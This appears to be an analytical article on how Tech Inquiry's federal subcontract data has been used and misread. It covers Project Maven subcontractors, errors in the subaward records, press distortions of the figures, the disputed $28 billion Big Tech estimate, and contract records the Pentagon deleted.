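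Venntel, another broker, received $57,000 for a data subscription under an Air Force contract with Alion Science and Technology. Several think tanks were on the same contract, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies ($700,000) and the Center for Advanced China Research ($6 million). Alion valued the whole contract at $769 million, so Venntel's share was less than 0.01%. Two subcontractors on a contract that large can easily be doing unrelated work.

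A recipient's name in the data can be misleading. The Fund for the City of New York told Poulson that it had only passed its $150,000 on to the American Geographical Society, for an ocean video mapping project. Poulson inferred that the Alion project had used Venntel's location data, because a subaward to another firm called for analysis of "commercially available sensor data". That is plausible, though the description does not name Venntel.

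His evidence on Project Maven is stronger. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and Google promised in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Poulson identified three of ECS Federal's prime contracts, known as Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, as connected with Maven. He did this through the subawards, some of whose descriptions name the project. He then added up what each subcontractor had received under the three contracts. These were the four largest technology recipients:

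| Subcontractor | Total | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | Machine learning for drone video and wide-area images |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | Facial recognition, and analysis of drone video and satellite images |
| Palantir | $24.2 million | Software licences |
| Amazon | $19.2 million | Object detection in video, and forecasting for COVID-19 relief |

These totals may include work outside Maven, as Amazon's COVID-19 forecasting suggests. The connection to Maven is well supported for Microsoft and Clarifai, which were doing the kind of image analysis that Maven exists for. It is much less clear what Palantir did, because its work is described as "software licenses."

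Google does not appear among the subcontractors, although the Pentagon had confirmed that it worked on Maven under ECS Federal. Poulson suggested that Google's subaward was undisclosed, or that it had worked under Carahsoft, a Google reseller that received $4.8 million. A simpler possibility is that Google worked under an earlier contract, since it was already working on Maven by April 2018 and the oldest of the three contracts began that September.

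The Carahsoft explanation is also possible, because the reporting rules don't cover every subcontract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, prime contractors in those years had to report only subcontracts worth at least $30,000 that they awarded directly. A firm working for a subcontractor would not appear in their reports.

Despite these gaps, the subawards for one ECS Federal contract with the Army were much more informative than the main record, which described the contract only as "SUNet Infrastructure Services", after a network for sharing unclassified data. Across that contract and a related one, Poulson found purchases of 136 licences for Babel X and 222 for Echosec, both of which can search social media, and four for Venntel. Palantir's $72.5 million was also for this project, but its description was "examine data and develop algorithms". ECS Federal gave the same description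 for several firms on the Kubera contract, so it is little help in working out what Palantir supplied.

### How reliable the subaward records are

Prime contractors write the subaward reports themselves, and the government has done little to check them. In *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023), GAO tested about six million records of subawards under federal grants. It found that 26% of the records unrelated to COVID-19 were probably duplicates, as were 11% of those for COVID-19 spending. Other records lacked information or contained impossibly large amounts.

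GAO did not test subcontracts under federal contracts, the kind Tech Inquiry uses, so its percentages do not apply to them. But contractors filed through the same system, which had few automatic checks, and probably made some of the same mistakes. A duplicate would inflate any total of several payments, such as Microsoft's $31.6 million. *Easy as PAI* does not describe a check for duplicates.

In March 2025, GSA moved subaward reporting to SAM.gov and added automatic checks, and the Treasury put warnings about data quality beside the results on USAspending.gov. GAO (2026) told a Senate committee in March 2026 that agencies had made progress on spending data but that challenges remained.

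Automatic checks can catch a missing field or an absurd amount, but are much less likely to catch a plausible payment that never happened. Ronald Lovelace's false $1 subawards to OpenAI were still public a year after the new checks began. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Lovelace warned they could have been for any amount. Lovelace has called for an audit of the whole procurement system. GSA's inspector general did not respond to questions about the flaw.

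A larger false entry could completely change a company's profile. The fake $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself was about ten times the two ECS Federal payments combined. Poulson phoned a former contracting officer, who confirmed having entered the fake subaward.

Few false entries will be that easy to trace. Asking the companies is a good way to check a surprising subaward, but most of those Poulson contacted in 2021 did not reply. A reader can also compare the total of the subawards with the amount the agency has obligated under the prime contract. If the total is higher, at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

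## How journalists, campaigners and researchers have used it

Poulson was the first to use the data publicly, in the 2020 report, which he wrote partly to answer critics of Google. In 2018 Google had promised not to renew its Project Maven contract and had adopted principles against building weapons. A few months later it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, citing those principles and its lack of some government certifications. The critics included General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and several business executives. Between them they called Google's position "treasonous" and part of a divide between Silicon Valley and the military that threatened national security.

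### Whether Silicon Valley had turned away from the military

Poulson cited the rankings in reply. Of the well-known technology companies he studied, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter appeared to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. He concluded that talk of a massive divide was "anecdotal and qualitatively false". He also thought the critics were inconsistent, because they described all of Silicon Valley as disconnected from weapons work but accused only Google of crossing a line.

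The rankings refute the claim that technology companies in general refuse to sell to the military. They are weaker evidence about Silicon Valley, because IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Dell, AT&T and Verizon are all based elsewhere. Poulson wrote that his conclusion would hold even without Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. But the top company on the list would still be "Hewlett Packard", which mostly refers to Perspecta, a Virginia firm that does IT work for the government and whose predecessors included older defence contractors.

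The critics also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on how much the industry sells. A few companies lead in AI, and a military that cannot use their best work may fall behind one that can. Google was a leader in AI research at the time, at least by the number of papers it published at two major conferences. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said he could not see how Google could pursue business in China and stay away from the US military. HP's computers, IBM's services and AT&T's networks don't address the worry about access to Google's researchers. Most of Microsoft's resale awards don't either, since few of them were for cloud computing.

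Poulson answered on moral grounds, rejecting the idea that a civilian institution has to do military work because it employs prominent researchers. That is a fair response to the charge of treason, but it doesn't settle whether the Pentagon had lost anything important.

Other evidence suggests that the military lost less than the critics feared. Google kept offering its ordinary cloud service to another Maven contractor. In 2020 Google hired the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, and about two weeks later it won a cloud contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies. The unit's head, Michael Brown, had already called the coverage of Maven "overblown". The Army, Navy and Air Force were buying NVIDIA's supercomputers for AI, and Microsoft and Clarifai were analysing drone footage under subawards that Poulson found in 2021.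 The military could evidently find other capable suppliers, though purchasing records cannot show whether their work was as good as Google's would have been.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, was over terms of use, which an award record doesn't include. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents, and it later approved Claude for classified systems. Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe the standoff in *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice. Anthropic wanted to keep the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted no company policy to limit its lawful uses. The two sides later broke off relations. The Intercept (2026) reported that the falling-out centered on a contract that had not been made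 public, and obtained more than 400 pages about the military's AI deals through a Freedom of Information lawsuit. A vendor ranking would have counted Anthropic as a supplier, since it was willing to sell to the Pentagon.

In his 2020 report, Poulson also claimed that US security officials openly criticize technology companies for complying with authoritarian governments only when those companies do little business with the Pentagon. His examples were Microsoft, which censored its Bing search engine in China; IBM, which sold a video surveillance system used in Rodrigo Duterte's Davao City; and Cisco, which was fighting a lawsuit over its work on China's internet censorship. All three ranked well above Google as defence contractors. The examples show that the Pentagon tolerated such conduct in its suppliers. They don't show that officials criticized Google to win its business, because that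 would require evidence of the officials' motives, which the database doesn't contain.

### How the press reported the 2020 findings

April Glaser wrote the first major story, for NBC News. According to its opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Thousands of contracts highlight quiet ties between Big Tech and U.S. military*, the research revealed thousands of previously unreported deals between technology companies and the Pentagon or federal law enforcement. At the time, many technology workers were objecting to such contracts but had trouble finding out about them. In a passage quoted on Laura Kalbag's blog, Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize protests at Google, told Glaser that companies reassure their own staff about surveillance work much as they market it to the public.

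The numbers changed as other outlets repeated them. In *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military*, an article for The Independent, Smith (2020) wrote that Microsoft had thousands of subcontracts "with law enforcement". This was a mistake, because Poulson's counts covered all 26 agencies he studied, including the armed forces. Smith also described an analysis of more than 30 million contracts, but this was probably the number of records, which is much higher than the number of contracts.

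A week later, *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (Stewart, 2020), an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, reported that Microsoft had "more than 5,000" subcontracts. The published report lists 6,860. "More than 5,000" may simply be a cautious description of that number, or the count may have grown. The report is dated 7 July 2020 but mentions documents that the government supplied on 17 July, the day after the interview, so Poulson must have edited it after the first stories appeared. Excluding the awards that only mention Microsoft is unlikely to explain the gap, because they were a small share of the list and 1,860 awards would be 27% of it.

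In the Marketplace interview, Poulson said that subcontracts go unnoticed and that this is "purposefully obscured". His example was Maven, where the federal records for ECS Federal's contract did not mention Google. The record supports his claim that subcontracts go unnoticed. Whether this is deliberate is less clear, because there is an innocent explanation for at least some of these arrangements. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* pointed out that subcontracting lets a firm without purchasing expertise sell to the Pentagon through one that has it. A company that uses a middleman for convenience may also welcome the lack of publicity.

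Unlike Poulson, Breaking Defense took the rankings as evidence about how the Pentagon buys. Officials had spent years courting small, agile companies, yet most of the money seemed to be going to very large ones. Peter Dixon, whose company Second Front Systems helps other companies sell to the military, said that the Pentagon takes years to adopt a technology, which is too long for a young firm that needs sales soon, and that products rarely get from prototype to regular use. If Dixon is right, there was a kind of divide between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, but slow purchasing caused more of it than any reluctance in Silicon Valley.

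That is plausible, but the report did not test it. Of the famous companies Poulson chose to study, only Palantir and Anduril were young military specialists. He did not add up what start-ups received as a group, and he noted that the Defense Innovation Unit bought mainly from start-ups. The finding about Palantir and Anduril is also out of date. Toh and Ayoub found that the two companies have since increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. In 2025 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion, and it has moved Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles contract to Anduril.

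### *Big Tech Sells War*

In September 2021, just before the twentieth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, the US campaign groups Action Center on Race and the Economy, LittleSis and MPower Change published the report *Big Tech Sells War*. It combines contract data on Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter from Tech Inquiry's search tool with the resale awards from Poulson's 2020 analysis.

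AFP's *Big Tech made billions during 'war on terror'* (2021) brought the findings to a wide audience and credited Tech Inquiry. The findings showed that Microsoft signed eight times as many federal contracts and subcontracts in 2019 as in 2015, and Amazon nearly five times as many. According to Common Dreams (2021), the five companies' contracts and subcontracts with the Department of Homeland Security grew 50-fold between 2007 and 2019, and Amazon's with the Pentagon grew 20-fold between 2012 and 2019.

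A count of contracts gives a $5,000 licence renewal the same weight as a $10 billion cloud contract. If an agency replaces one large purchase with ten small orders, the count rises tenfold even if the agency spends no more. A company that starts with a handful of contracts can also multiply that number quickly, which probably explains part of the 50-fold and 20-fold figures.

The 2015 baseline may also be incomplete. Poulson's 2020 rankings covered awards signed or changed since the start of 2016. His lists of resale awards included some older ones, such as sales of Google products to the Army in 2009, but it is unclear whether they covered 2015 as fully as 2019. If they didn't, some of the reported growth came from incomplete data for 2015. An increase is still believable, because federal agencies were moving to commercial cloud computing in those years, but the exact multiples are much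 less certain.

A more serious problem is that the groups wrote that four agencies had "spent" at least $44.5 billion on the companies' services since 2004, including $43.8 billion by the Pentagon. According to their own methodology, these amounts are total potential value, not spending. The total is so large that it probably includes Microsoft's two biggest military contracts, the augmented-reality goggles ($22 billion) and JEDI ($10 billion), which together would make up nearly three-quarters of the Pentagon's share. The Pentagon had cancelled JEDI two months before the report came out. A year after the report, FPDS listed only $397 million in obligations for the goggles (Poulson, 2022, *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*).

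Common Dreams went further, reporting that the companies had "profited" by at least $44 billion, which treats the maximum possible sales as earnings. The groups also calculated that $44 billion could feed Afghanistan's whole population 15 times over, but that comparison doesn't work if most of the money was never committed. The groups said their figures were very likely too low because many contracts are secret. That is reasonable for the number of contracts, but using potential value inflates the dollar total, probably by much more than secrecy reduces it.

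The groups also had trouble fitting every company into their argument. Poulson had found that Facebook and Twitter stayed out of major military and police work. He found 172 resale awards for Facebook and 43 for Twitter, but he described their government business as mainly advertising for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded broadcasters, and to a lesser degree the State Department. The campaign's main example for Facebook was $350,000 of advertising that promoted, among other things, a government-funded news outlet called "Extremism Watch". The groups suggested that this could influence billions of people, though the sum amounts to about a hundredth of a cent for each of Facebook's 2.7 billion users.

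### The $28 billion estimate

*How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War research project, cites Tech Inquiry's best-known finding, that the US awarded about $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) between 2018 and 2022. The total comes from Poulson's 2022 report, which gives $13.5 billion for Microsoft, $10.2 billion for Amazon and $4.26 billion for Alphabet.

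The $28 billion is not a sum of payments, and nobody could get it by adding up records in the database. Poulson combined public contract records with press reports of classified deals, and estimated the value of each large award by hand. Four contracts account for most of the total:

| Contract | How Poulson valued it | Microsoft | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA cloud contract | $10 billion, split evenly among five companies | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
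| Pentagon cloud contract (JWCC) | $9 billion ceiling, split evenly among four companies | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| NSA cloud contract | Halfway between Amazon's bid and the $10 billion ceiling | None | $5.24 billion | None |
| Army goggles | $5 billion, well below the $22 billion ceiling | $5 billion | None | None |
| All other awards (by subtraction) | Mostly individual records | $4.25 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.01 billion |

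The four contracts add up to about $23 billion, or 82% of the estimate. Almost all of Alphabet's figure comes from two equal shares that Poulson assumed for lack of better information. He wrote that he would guess Amazon got more of the CIA contract than Google, but had no evidence for a different split.

Some of these assumptions were probably too high. Poulson included JWCC before the Pentagon had awarded it, and he counted $6.75 billion for three of the companies by assuming that the Pentagon would eventually spend the full $9 billion. Toh and Ayoub report that the goggles project never produced an effective prototype before the Army handed the contract to Anduril, so Microsoft is unlikely to receive close to $5 billion from it. Poulson may have counted too little for the CIA contract, since the agency had put its value at "tens of billions" over 15 years and he counted only ten.

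Poulson was right that a total based on the official figures at USAspending.gov would be badly misleading. In August 2022, the site listed $92.3 million in obligations to Amazon, less than a hundredth of his estimate, because it leaves out classified contracts and credits resold cloud services to the reseller. But his own total depends so heavily on a few guesses that it could easily be wrong by many billions.

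González's summary includes a warning about secrecy but not these assumptions. "Awarded from 2018 to 2022" also sounds like five years of income, but the figure includes money the companies might receive over a decade or more. In the paper's executive summary, González strengthens the claim to "at least $28 billion" from military and intelligence agencies. Poulson's report doesn't support "at least", because a midpoint can be too high. His total also covers the whole federal government, though this makes little difference, since he attributed more than 98% of it to military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

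Another comparison in the 2022 report is more reliable. Poulson found that Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, was worth about $1.2 billion, compared with about $470 million for all the two companies' public contracts since 2018 with Canada, the European Union and its four closest trading partners. The result doesn't depend on how Google and Amazon divide the Israeli money, though classified European contracts could change it. During this research Poulson also found a link on an Israeli government site to Google's training materials for Nimbus, and The Intercept based a story on them in July 2022.

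Toh and Ayoub analysed defence procurement data themselves for a Brennan Center report and concluded that the Pentagon's contracts with companies that specialize in AI have grown enormously since 2020. Their report is more useful as a comparison with Tech Inquiry's work than as an example of its use.

### Records that the government deleted

In 2024, two of the ECS Federal contracts that Poulson had described three years earlier disappeared from the federal sites. One was the $142 million Maven contract known as Pavement, to analyze drone and satellite surveillance. The other was a related $52.25 million contract to gather open-source and commercially available data on the Army's SUNet network. Tech Inquiry had kept copies of both, and users could still find them by searching its site for the contract numbers W911QX20C0019 and W911QX19F0086.

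Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that ten days after he asked the Pentagon for an explanation, an official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Section 4.606(c) lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can keep out of FPDS, including those that would compromise national security or reveal classified information. Section 4.606(d) exempts agencies that the regulation does not cover, such as the CIA. The Pentagon would not say which exempt agency was involved, or whether it was relying on the national security grounds.

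The first provision is easier to apply, since Maven is an intelligence programme and details of its suppliers could be sensitive. The second is puzzling because the Army has to follow the regulation, though it would make sense if another agency was the real customer. Poulson mentions that the CIA's chief technology officer had held the same post at the Pentagon office that once ran Maven, but that is very weak evidence that the CIA was paying for the contract. Neither provision explains what had changed since the government first published the records.

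Tech Inquiry's database is hardest to replace as a source of contract records that have been deleted from federal data. USAspending.gov takes its contract data from FPDS, so a record withheld from FPDS is missing from both, and a reader who looked there after the deletion would see no sign that the contracts had existed. Tech Inquiry's copies don't show what happened to the contracts afterwards, and readers have to trust that it preserved them accurately, although Poulson's 2021 report provides a check. Comparing the whole archive with the current federal data could reveal other deletions. The archive only contains records that Tech Inquiry imported before they were deleted, so its ability to preserve new ones depends on the importer still working.

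Poulson's best-known discovery of 2025 came from a government site rather than Tech Inquiry's database. In August he noticed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli spyware company. ICE had signed it in September 2024 and suspended it on 8 October, after the Biden White House began a review under an executive order limiting government purchases of spyware. The new record's stated purpose was "to lift the stop work order". In *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*, Poulson credited FPDS, where the change was public a few days before he expected it on USAspending.gov.

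He connected the decision to Paragon's purchase by an American private equity firm, which had merged it into the Virginia company REDLattice. The timing fits, but no reason is recorded for lifting the order, and the change of administration is another possible cause. The record was newsworthy because of its one-line description. The contract was far too small to stand out in a ranking by value, and Poulson could have found the same entry without Tech Inquiry's database.
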